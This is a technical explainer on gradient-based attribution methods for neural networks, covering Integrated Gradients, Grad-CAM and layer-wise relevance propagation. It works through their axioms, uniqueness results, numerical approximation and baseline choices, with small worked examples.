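# Model-specific explanation methods for neural networks: Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and their relatives

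## What model-specific explanation methods read from a network

Model-specific explanation methods use a neural network's gradients, activations or layer types to work out which parts of an input led to a particular output. Model-agnostic methods do the same job using only the model's inputs and outputs. Three widely used model-specific methods are Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which all date from 2015 to 2017. Researchers have since adapted them to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

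A classifier that turns any photograph into 1,000 scores, one per class, might give a high "boxer" score to a photograph of a boxer dog sitting beside a cat. An attribution assigns each pixel a number for how much it contributed to that score. Drawn over the photograph, the numbers form a heatmap, also known as a saliency map.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a score can be divided among features in infinitely many ways, because there is only one known score and as many unknowns as features. Every method therefore adds its own assumptions, which depend on what it can read from the network.

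### The parts of a network that the methods use

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds a learned constant (the bias) and puts each result through a non-linear function. The numbers that come out are activations. A common non-linear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network small enough to work through by hand:

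$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3, 1) the inner activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Explanations usually start from the target score, which is the score of the class being explained before softmax. The probability of "boxer", for example, can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using the score when generating images to maximise a class.

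The gradient measures how fast the target score changes as each input changes slightly. Backpropagation computes it by starting at the score and multiplying local slopes backwards, layer by layer. In the small network at (3, 1), every ReLU has a positive input and so a slope of 1. The gradient is +1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. A ReLU with a negative input has a slope of 0, so no gradient passes back through it. Deep-learning libraries already include backpropagation because training uses it to adjust the weights. An explanation method keeps the weights fixed and continues the computation back to the pixels.

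Image networks often use convolution, in which a small filter slides over the image and its response at each position fills one cell of a grid called a feature map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that the last convolutional layer of two classic image networks, VGG and AlexNet, has feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell still corresponds to a region of the image. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every activation from the layer below, lose that correspondence.

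Transformers cut the input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represent each token as a vector. Attention layers mix these vectors. From them the network computes queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values, and the attention weights

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\big),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector, set how much of each token's value goes into every other token. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so information can bypass the block. Normalisation layers rescale each token's vector using statistics of that same vector, such as its mean and variance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that attention weights and normalisation statistics both depend on the input. A convolutional filter, by contrast, has the same weights for every photograph, and the difference causes trouble for relevance propagation.

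### What access each kind of method needs

Occlusion is the simplest model-agnostic method. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output. In the procedure Bau describes in *Salience Maps* (2024), a small grey square moves across the picture, and the heatmap records how far the class score drops at each position. For one photograph, the "Pomeranian" score depended heavily on the dog's face. A single heatmap takes hundreds of runs of the network, and the choice of a grey square over a blur or a circle is arbitrary.

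LIME also removes parts of the input, but many at a time and in random combinations. It fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original, and uses the fitted coefficients as the attributions. KernelSHAP runs a similar regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal Shapley values. In game theory, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, class these methods as needing only black-box access. They can run on a decision tree or on a commercial model whose interface returns only scores.

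A model-specific method needs the model itself, loaded in software that can run backpropagation or record activations. With this access, one forward and one backward pass can produce a number for every pixel. Someone who can only send photographs to the model and receive scores cannot normally use such a method.

### Plain gradients and gradient times input

The gradient alone already gives an attribution. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a two-class prediction at a point $x_0$ as the gradient of the class probability $p$:

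$$\eta(x_0)=\nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}$$

The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. One demonstration used measurements of iris flowers, with a classifier separating *Iris versicolor* from two other species. *Iris setosa* flowers differed from *versicolor* by having a smaller petal area, and *Iris virginica* flowers by having a larger one. The two explanations point in opposite directions, which a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would hide.

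Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to convolutional networks. Their argument starts from a linear model, $S_c(I)=w_c^\top I+b_c$, where $S_c$ is the target score for class $c$ and $I$ is the image written as one long vector. Here the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

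$$S_c(I)\approx w^\top I+b,\qquad w=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

The heatmap takes the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour channels. It costs one backward pass.

To test whether the maps were useful, Simonyan and colleagues turned them into boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error, counting the five top-ranked classes for each image, was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The network had been trained only on class labels, so the gradient carries information about where an object is. But the challenge measured how well the maps located objects, which does not show whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

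A plain gradient measures sensitivity: large values mark the pixels where the smallest change would move the score most. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, put it, gradient methods explain the score's derivatives and not the score itself. In a linear model a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, and people who debug linear models routinely inspect those products. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the gradient as the deep network's counterpart of the weight, which gives gradient times input:

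$$a_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For a transformer $x_i$ is a whole token vector, so the product becomes a dot product and yields one number per token.

In the small network at (3, 1), gradient times input gives 3 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. These sum to 2, but the output is 1, because the network also adds a bias of −1 that belongs to neither input. Gradient times input also gives zero to any feature whose value is zero, so a black pixel gets no credit even when the network is identifying a black cat. Both methods give zero wherever the score is flat, a problem called saturation that Integrated Gradients addresses.

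### Three degrees of dependence on architecture

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at many points between the actual input and a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. It requires only that the model be differentiable, and Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, part of the documentation for an open-source explanation library, lists it as applicable to any such model. Sundararajan and colleagues ran it on image, text and chemistry networks without altering any of them.

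Grad-CAM needs feature maps as well as gradients. It uses the gradients to weight the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer and then adds the weighted maps together, so the layer's activations must lie on a grid that matches the image. Captum lists a convolutional layer as a requirement, and a catalogue of explanation techniques from the Alan Turing Institute tags Grad-CAM as architecture-specific. Its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), worked on fewer networks because it required the averaged feature maps to feed directly into the final scoring layer. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained first.

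Of these methods, LRP depends most on the architecture. It divides the target score among the units of the layer below, then divides each share again until it reaches the input. Every operation needs a rule for dividing this score, called relevance. In the usual rules, given by Arras and colleagues, a linear layer divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, and an element-wise activation function passes it through unchanged. Transformers needed more rules. Ali and colleagues, in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), identified attention heads and normalisation as the components that break conservation, the property that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, when gradient times input determines the shares. They wrote new rules for both. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) sets out separate rules for linear layers, for the product of attention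 weights and values, and for softmax. LRP may therefore not work on a new kind of layer until someone derives a rule for it, while Integrated Gradients still works as long as the layer has a gradient.

LRP can sometimes be applied to a model without layers by rewriting the model as a layered network. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) did this for support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They rewrote each classifier as a three-layer network with exactly the same decision boundary and propagated relevance through that network. LRP therefore needs a layered form with a rule for each step, but the model doesn't have to be trained in that form.

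### Why classifications disagree about Integrated Gradients

Published taxonomies disagree on whether Integrated Gradients is model-specific. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists it with Grad-CAM as model-specific. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) does the same because it says the method analyses activations. This is true of class activation maps but not of Integrated Gradients. Bley and colleagues call it model-agnostic because it treats the model as a function and evaluates only that function and its gradient. Sarpong and Commey mark it as model-specific with the qualification "diff.", for differentiable.

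The disagreement comes from mixing up the access a method needs with the things its result depends on. In practice, Integrated Gradients needs backpropagation through the network's internals. Yet its result depends only on the function that the network computes, a property called implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a second small network:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

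The inner parts of $f$ and $g$ differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output zero, so the networks agree on every input. At (3, 1), both have a gradient of (1, −1), and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each activation with its value at a reference input, give different attributions for $f$ and $g$.

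The chain rule explains the result, because multiplying true slopes through an intermediate step always gives the same answer as taking the slope directly. LRP and DeepLIFT replace slopes with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sarpong and Commey inconsistently list LRP as invariant under its standard rules in one table and as only conditionally invariant in another. The counterexample shows that LRP is not always invariant. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, among the methods that satisfy invariance. Integrated Gradients therefore belongs with the model-agnostic methods when methods are grouped by what their results depend on.

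Integrated Gradients can, in principle, work without access to a model's internals. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) notes that finite differences can supply the derivatives, which means changing one feature slightly, running the model again, and dividing the change in output by the change in the feature. This is easy for a formula with five variables. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient would take more than 150,000 runs, and Integrated Gradients needs many gradients. For neural networks of any realistic size, the method is therefore model-specific in practice, because it isn't feasible to run without that access.

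Implementation invariance also has a limitation. The activation that carries $x_1$ is 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$, but an attribution that depends only on the overall function can't reflect this difference. Such an attribution is enough to explain how pixels affect the score. Explaining how a particular network computes that score also requires attributions to its internal parts.

### What an attribution leaves out

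Attributions do not describe how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of their paper, where they list feature interactions and the network's logic as unaddressed. For example, at the input (1, 1), gradient times input gives each feature 1 both for a model that computes $x_1+x_2$ and for one that computes $x_1x_2$. Setting both features to zero lowers the sum by 2 but the product by only 1, and the attributions do not show this difference.

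Gradients are also unreliable for predicting the effect of a large change. In $f$ at (3, 1), the gradient for $x_2$ is −1. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 lowers the output by 1, to zero. Raising it to 3 lowers the output no further, because the outer ReLU has switched off, although extrapolating from the gradient gives a fall of 2. Integrated Gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point, but its attributions still apply only to the comparison between the input and the chosen baseline.

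Sarpong and Commey also distinguish an attribution from a causal effect, which is the change in the prediction if someone intervened on the feature from outside. Suppose a lending model's attribution credits an approval mostly to the applicant's income. The model might still approve the same person after a pay cut, or still refuse a rejected applicant after a pay rise, since savings and debts would probably change too. Working out the effect requires assumptions about how the features influence one another, and none of these methods can get those assumptions from the network.

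## How to compute Integrated Gradients

A plain gradient gives a feature no credit once the target score has levelled off, even if that feature caused the whole rise. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, after which the output stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Only $x$ has changed, so its attribution should be 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give it an attribution of zero. In image classifiers, the same flaw makes gradients highlight irrelevant features. The paper's example is a photograph of a fireboat.

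Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input, instead of reading it only at the end:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the target score, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from $x'$ to $x$. The integral is the average slope of $F$ with respect to feature $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in that feature.

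In the example, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1.

The formula also handles the bias that caused problems for gradient times input in the two-input network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the bias of −1 keeps the output at zero until the halfway point. After that, the gradients with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −1. The attributions are therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

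### Replacing the integral with a sum

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network. The usual approximation takes the gradient at $m$ equally spaced points and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x_i')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps, the points in the one-input example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 0.8, when it should be 1. With 51 steps, 25 of the points lie below 1, and the attribution is 2 × 25/51, or about 0.98. For any odd number of steps $m$, the attribution is $1-1/m$.

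The error comes from the interval that contains the bend at $x=1$, where the sum uses one slope but the function has two. With only one step, the gradient is evaluated only at the input, so if the baseline is zero, the formula equals gradient times input.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. In the one-input example, 21 steps are enough. A deep network's output can bend many times along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system they describe as highly nonlinear. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, although software can process many steps together as a batch.

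### The procedure in order

1. Choose the target score. This means picking a class and deciding whether to explain its score before softmax or its probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ as a number between 0 and 1, which fits a probability, while Sarpong and Commey use the score before softmax. The attributions will account for a change in whichever of the two $F$ represents.
2. Set a baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. They recommend checking that the target score there is close to zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself and not just a difference between two outputs.
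3. Create $m$ inputs at equal intervals along the line from the baseline to the input.
4. Compute the gradient of the target score at each of them, and average the gradients feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the feature's value in the input and its value in the baseline.
6. Check completeness. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with $F(x)-F(x')$. If the two differ by more than a few percent, increase $m$ and repeat.

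The check in the last step can miss errors that cancel. Suppose a model computes $f(x_1)-f(x_2)$, with $f$ as above, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The score is zero at both ends. Five steps give attributions of 0.8 and −0.8, which pass the check because they add up to zero, but the true values are 1 and −1. Repeating the calculation with many more steps and comparing the individual attributions reveals the error. With 51 steps, the attributions are about 0.98 and −0.98.

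When the attributions add up to the prediction score, each can be read as a share of it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given biological target, using inputs that describe atoms and pairs of atoms. For one molecule, the pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

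In another version of the chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The architecture did not fully mix information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers and kinds of bonds contributed identically. Attributions are useful for finding such faults because implausible values can be checked against the network's design.

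### Text models

A language model receives each token as an identification number. Token 150 is not meaningfully halfway between tokens 100 and 200, so Integrated Gradients can't usefully interpolate between these numbers or take gradients with respect to them. The network's first layer replaces each number with a learned vector, called the token's embedding. Embeddings can vary continuously, so Integrated Gradients treats them as the input.

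Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the baseline for each token, even though it may not be the embedding of any real word. They argue that this works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, and the zero vector is the shortest possible.

The procedure then produces one attribution for every dimension of every embedding, which can mean hundreds of numbers per token. Individual dimensions rarely mean anything to a reader, so the usual step is to add them up. For token $t$ with an embedding of $d$ dimensions:

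$$a_t=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{IG}_{t,j}$$

Adding a token's attributions across its embedding dimensions, with their signs, preserves completeness because the total stays the same, whereas taking absolute values first would not. However, large positive and negative attributions can cancel, leaving the token with a sum near zero even though the score depends heavily on its embedding. The attributions for a pixel's red, green and blue values are added in the same way.

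One of the text networks in the 2017 paper classified questions by the type of answer they required, such as a number, a date or yes/no. The highest attributions mostly fell on phrases that a person writing classification rules would choose, such as "how many" for a number. They also suggested a new rule based on the phrase "total number". However, in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" pushed the network towards yes/no. That association comes from the training data and would make a poor rule.

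For the translation system, the baseline set every embedding to zero except those marking the start and end of the sentence. The attributions roughly matched German words to their English counterparts, with most of the attribution for "morgen" going to "morning".

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the formula by its mathematical properties because they distrusted tests on data. One common test alters the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the score falls. But the altered images look unnatural, and the score might fall only because the network has never seen anything like them. In every test they could think of, a bad result could come from the altered data, the model or the attribution method, with no way to tell which. They therefore listed properties, or axioms, that an attribution method should have:

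- *Sensitivity.* If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called *dummy*, gives zero to any feature that the function does not depend on.
- *Implementation invariance.* Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Training can arrive at different weights for the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues think an explanation should not change with such accidents.
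- *Linearity.* If a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. This is useful when several models vote.
- *Completeness.* The attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.
- *Symmetry.* Suppose swapping two features never changes the function. If the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

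Most of these properties are easy to verify. The formula uses only the function's gradients, which do not depend on how a network implements the function. Derivatives and integrals are linear. A feature that the function ignores has a slope of zero everywhere. If two symmetric features have equal values at both ends of the straight line, they have equal values all along it, so their slopes match too.

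Completeness takes a few lines. Let $g(\alpha)=F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the score along the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)=F(x)-F(x')$ on the left and turns each term of the sum on the right into $\mathrm{IG}_i$. Sensitivity follows because the factor $x_i-x_i'$ makes the attribution zero for any feature that equals its baseline value. If only one feature differs from its baseline, its attribution must therefore equal the whole difference $F(x)-F(x')$.

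The proof needs care with ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous. The 2017 paper assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1.

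The proof uses a stronger condition, Lipschitz continuity, which limits the change in output to a fixed multiple of the change in input. Common deep networks meet this condition. The line must also not run along a bend in the function. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the two features are tied at every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so neither slope exists anywhere on the line and Integrated Gradients is undefined. Software still returns numbers because it assigns slopes to ties by convention.

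### How Integrated Gradients differs from Shapley values

Shapley values also satisfy these axioms when features switch one at a time from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this version Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Its attributions can still differ from those of Integrated Gradients.

For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line $(\alpha,3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller value. The slopes are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ throughout, so the attributions are (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can switch from baseline to input. If $x_1$ switches first, the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ follows and raises it to 1, so $x_2$ gets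 all the credit. In the other order, $x_1$ gets it all, so the average is (½, ½). Symmetry does not decide between the two answers because the features have different values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

Both methods come from economics, where they are used to divide the cost of a shared service among its users. In this analogy, the model is the cost function, a feature's value is a user's demand, and the feature's attribution is that user's share of the cost. Integrated Gradients is the Aumann-Shapley rule from 1974, which charges each user, per unit of demand, their average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero.

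We can see the connection by applying Shapley's averaging over orders to small units of demand instead of whole users. In the example, we cut $x_1$ into 100 small units and $x_2$ into 300, then add them all in random order. At nearly every stage there is about three times as much $x_2$ as $x_1$, so only another unit of $x_1$ can raise the minimum. As the units shrink, the random route approaches the straight line.

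Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also divide a product differently. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets 100/101. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the product stays at zero until both features have changed from 0 to 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* uses a similar product and calls the even split naive. The two methods agree for $x_1x_2$.

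In practice, Integrated Gradients also takes much less computation than exact Shapley values. An exact Shapley value averages over $n!$ orders for $n$ features. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and following even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated Gradients needs a few hundred runs at most.

### Is it the only method that satisfies the axioms?

The 2017 paper claimed that Integrated Gradients satisfies good axioms, and also argued in two stages that it is essentially the only choice. Later work found a gap in each stage.

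The argument starts from a wider family called path methods, which replace the straight line with any path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i^{\gamma}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

Sundararajan and colleagues said that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing a cost-sharing theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

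Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that Friedman's theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that no share of the cost is negative. Under those assumptions, every method that satisfies the required axioms is an average of path methods with monotone paths, along which no feature ever moves backwards. Neural networks break both assumptions because a feature can lower a score as well as raise it.

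Their counterexample uses $F=x_1x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). On the first leg, $F$ stays at 0 because $x_1$ is zero. On the second, $F$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x_1$ grows, so $x_1$ gets 1. On the third, $F$ falls back to 0 as $x_2$ shrinks, so $x_2$ gets −1. The attributions (1, −1) add up to zero, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. Yet $x_2$ gets −1 despite having the same value in the input as in the baseline, and no monotone path could produce a negative attribution here.

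Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the score. The methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to $F$ a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the linear function's contribution. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along bends in $F$.

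The claim about symmetry failed because the axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight in such cases and curved otherwise, and these also satisfy the axiom. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which bends the path to reduce noise in heatmaps, proves that its method also preserves symmetry, so the axiom does not rule out curved paths with a practical use.

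Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then looked for axioms that do single out the method. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in May 2025, they prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method satisfying any one of these combinations:

| Methods considered | Axioms | What the distinctive axiom requires |
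|---|---|---|
| Methods using a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units leaves its attribution the same |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to feature values |
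| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit of change is not greater either |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth (analytic) functions | A rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | Features share a product of powers in proportion to their exponents |

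The first combination repairs the symmetry argument. Affine scale invariance means, for example, that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, must not change the attributions. Rescaling each feature can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones. Every pair of features then starts at the same value and ends at the same value, so symmetry applies to all of them and the path must be a straight line. It remains straight when the rescaling is undone.

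Sundararajan and Najmi had claimed uniqueness on grounds similar to the second combination, but their proof also treated neural networks as cost-sharing problems without justification. Lundstrom and colleagues responded with a counterexample, a method for one-feature models that assigns $F(x')-F(x)$, which is the correct attribution with its sign reversed. The method is linear and does not depend on units, but it cannot be reduced to cost shares in the way the proof required. Non-decreasing positivity rules this method out.

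These theorems restore the claim of uniqueness, but only if one accepts the extra axioms. Proportionality, for instance, makes obvious sense for investors in the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for the inputs of a machine-learning model. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

### Choices that the axioms leave open

No additive method that satisfies dummy can combine scale invariance, the economists' version of proportionality and demand monotonicity, though all three are attractive. Demand monotonicity means that if the function never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not reduce its attribution. Friedman and Moulin (1995) proved in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* that Aumann-Shapley is the only method in this class with both scale invariance and this version of proportionality. The random-order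 methods, which include the Shapley value, instead combine scale invariance with demand monotonicity.

Integrated Gradients does not satisfy demand monotonicity, as the minimum function shows. With a baseline of (0, 0) and $x_1$ fixed at 1, raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 3 raises the output from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the attribution of $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0, because $x_2$ is no longer the smaller value. Its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (1, 3), however, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 19 and 45. Someone explaining a credit score might care more about demand monotonicity than proportionality, since an applicant would find it strange for a higher income to receive a smaller attribution.

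The axioms don't guarantee stable attributions either. For the same minimum function, the input (1, 0.99) gets attributions of (0, 0.99), while (1, 1.01) gets (1, 0). Increasing the second feature by 0.02 moves all the credit to the first, although the output changes by only 0.01. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that bends from ReLU and max functions can cause these abrupt changes in Integrated Gradients. They also bound how fast the attributions can change when the gradient changes smoothly.

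The axioms also don't determine the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that for $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives (½, ½), while (1, 0) gives (0, 1). Both answers satisfy every axiom, because each correctly explains a different comparison. Only the first combination in the table starts from single-path methods, and the others derive the straight line, so Sarpong and Commey overstate when they add that all the uniqueness results fix the path in advance. But all the results assume that an explanation compares one input with one baseline and consists of one number per feature. They also don't address whether the network behaves sensibly on the inputs in between, such as a photograph dimmed to a tenth of its brightness, although the gradients at those points count as much as the gradient at the photograph itself.

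## How to choose the baseline and the path for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients explains why the score at the input differs from the score at the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines which difference it explains. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this to the way people assign blame, by imagining what would have happened without the suspected cause. But a network needs a value for every pixel, so the user must choose a value to represent a pixel's absence.

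Suppose a classifier has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and computes

$$F(x_1,x_2)=2-2x_1+x_2$$

The score rises as the first pixel gets darker and as the second gets brighter. The image (0, 1), with a black first pixel and a white second pixel, gets the highest possible score of 3. Because the slopes are constant, each attribution is a slope multiplied by that pixel's change from the baseline:

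| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (½, ½) | 1.5 | 1 | ½ |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness. With the black baseline, the first pixel gets zero attribution, although its slope is twice the second pixel's. The first pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, so it can't account for the image's higher score.

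*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same thing happening in a real network, the image classifier Inception V4. With a black baseline, the heatmap for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with that colour. The paper also gives the medical example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a blood sugar reading of zero would get no attribution, even though it would be fatal.

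### How the common baselines fail

The **mean** of the training data can still be a single colour, though it seems more neutral than black. Sarpong and Commey note that for ImageNet it is a uniform grey image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a mean baseline on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model whose state moves between two lobes. All three variables received low attributions near the centre, where the input barely differs from the baseline. The study also warns that in high dimensions the mean may be a state that never occurs.

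Sturmfels and colleagues tried to avoid baseline values that match the image by using a **maximum-distance** baseline, which gives each pixel the valid value farthest from its own. This baseline looks like a crude negative of the photograph and still shows the object's outline, so it doesn't represent missing information.

A **blurred** copy of the input removes detail but keeps the broad areas of colour. A pixel in the middle of a plain area has nearly the same value after blurring, so it gets little attribution. The heatmap therefore favours edges and texture.

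With **random noise**, some baseline pixels will happen to match the input and lose their attribution. Averaging over many draws fixes this but takes more computation. Noise can also preserve useful properties of the data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used noise with the mean and variance of real brain recordings, which disrupts patterns over time but keeps the overall signal level. The study also used a zero baseline to check how stable the attributions were.

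**Expected Gradients**, which Erion and colleagues introduced, uses the training data as baselines. It draws a random training example $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the line to the input, computes one term of Integrated Gradients there, and averages over many draws:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

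Expected Gradients attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score of the training examples. For a linear model, they equal the attributions from the mean baseline. In a deep network they can differ, because the gradients vary between the lines that connect different baselines to the input. Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients to converge. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

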